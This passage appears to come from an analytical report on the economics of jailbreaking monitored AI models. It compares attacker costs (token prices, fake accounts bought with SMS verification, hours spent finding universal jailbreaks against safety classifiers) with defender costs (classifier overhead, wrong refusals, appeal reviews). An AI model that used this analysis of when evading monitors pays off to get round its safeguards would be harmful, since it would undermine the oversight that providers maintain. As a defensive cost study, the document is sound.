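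For a current model, the cost depends on its price per token. If an attempt uses 100 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and the model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, each attempt costs 0.8 cents and 10,000 attempts cost $80. These prices are illustrative, and short refusals would cost less.

Account-level monitoring adds the price of new accounts to an attacker's costs. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of the text-message check that many sites require for a new account. In the year to July 2025, it was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID, so 900 accounts would cost $72, $90, $234 and $4,437. These figures cover social media and other commercial sites, and fake accounts would cost more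 at an AI company that also required a payment card. Bought verifications also often fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked only 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

If an attempt costs m, the classifier flags a share f of attempts, an account costs A and the company closes it after k flags, the average cost of one success is about

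(m + fA/k) / p.

A patch lowers p and monitoring raises the cost of each attempt, so their effects multiply. The next table uses the 2024 price of an attempt on GPT-4o and assumes that monitoring flags 90% of attempts and the provider closes an account after ten flags. The last column also assumes a patch as effective as the one Peng and colleagues tested on unseen variants.

| Monitoring | Cost per success at p = 0.1% | After a patch that divides p by 15 |
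|---|---|---|
| None | $0.54 | $8 |
| Accounts at the US price | $24 | $359 |
| Accounts at the Japanese price | $444 | about $6,660 |

In this example, more expensive accounts raise the attacker's costs more than the patch does. But even the highest figure would not deter a well-funded group that badly wanted one answer. A universal jailbreak against classifiers built for deployment costs much more, mainly in skilled labour. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four against Anthropic's older classifiers, and the one against the joint classifier took 100 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is an average of $2,700 each for the older classifiers and $10,000 for the joint classifier, though the finder can reuse or sell the result.

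### What a defence costs

The attacker pays only for their own attempts, while the company pays to screen everyone's requests. For a service that spends $100 million a year on running its model, the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would add $23.7 million, and the roughly 1% overhead of the 2026 system would add about $1 million.

The number of wrong refusals also grows with traffic. At ten million requests a day, a rate of 0.38% means 38,000 wrong refusals a day, and a rate of 0.05% means 5,000. Lost customers and delayed research are hard to price, but if each wrong refusal cost users ten cents, even the lower rate would cost them about $180,000 a year.

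Staff time depends on how much of the work the company automates. Handling Sangfor's 15 threats would take staff 30 hours at two hours each, or 600 to 1,350 hours if each manual update took 40 to 90 hours. Retraining occupied eight specialised processors for about six hours per update, a small expense for a company. Appeals may cost more. Reviewing the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in six months would take more than 60 full-time reviewers if each appeal took ten minutes.

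These totals are far larger than the cost of any single attack, but the company spreads them over all its customers and uses the same safeguard against every attacker. A service with a billion requests a month can easily justify spending $100,000 a month on a classifier, which adds a hundredth of a cent to each request. A small company with few customers may not be able to afford the staff to investigate failures, even if the classifier is cheap.

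Attackers have the advantage when they need only one answer, the chance p that an attempt succeeds is not tiny, and new accounts are easy to get. Their advantage grows if they can tell immediately whether an attempt worked while the company learns of it late or never. Publishing a jailbreak lets thousands of people use it without repeating the work of finding it, but also makes it easier for the company to find and patch.

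The company has the advantage when an attacker needs many correct answers over several weeks, because each request is another chance to detect the project and each patch can force the attacker to start again. It also benefits when a patch covers a whole class of variants, or when a closed account is expensive to replace. But once jailbreaking a monitored model takes more money or effort than getting similar help from a downloadable one, a sensible attacker will switch, and further spending on the safeguard restricts access only to the abilities that the downloadable model lacks.
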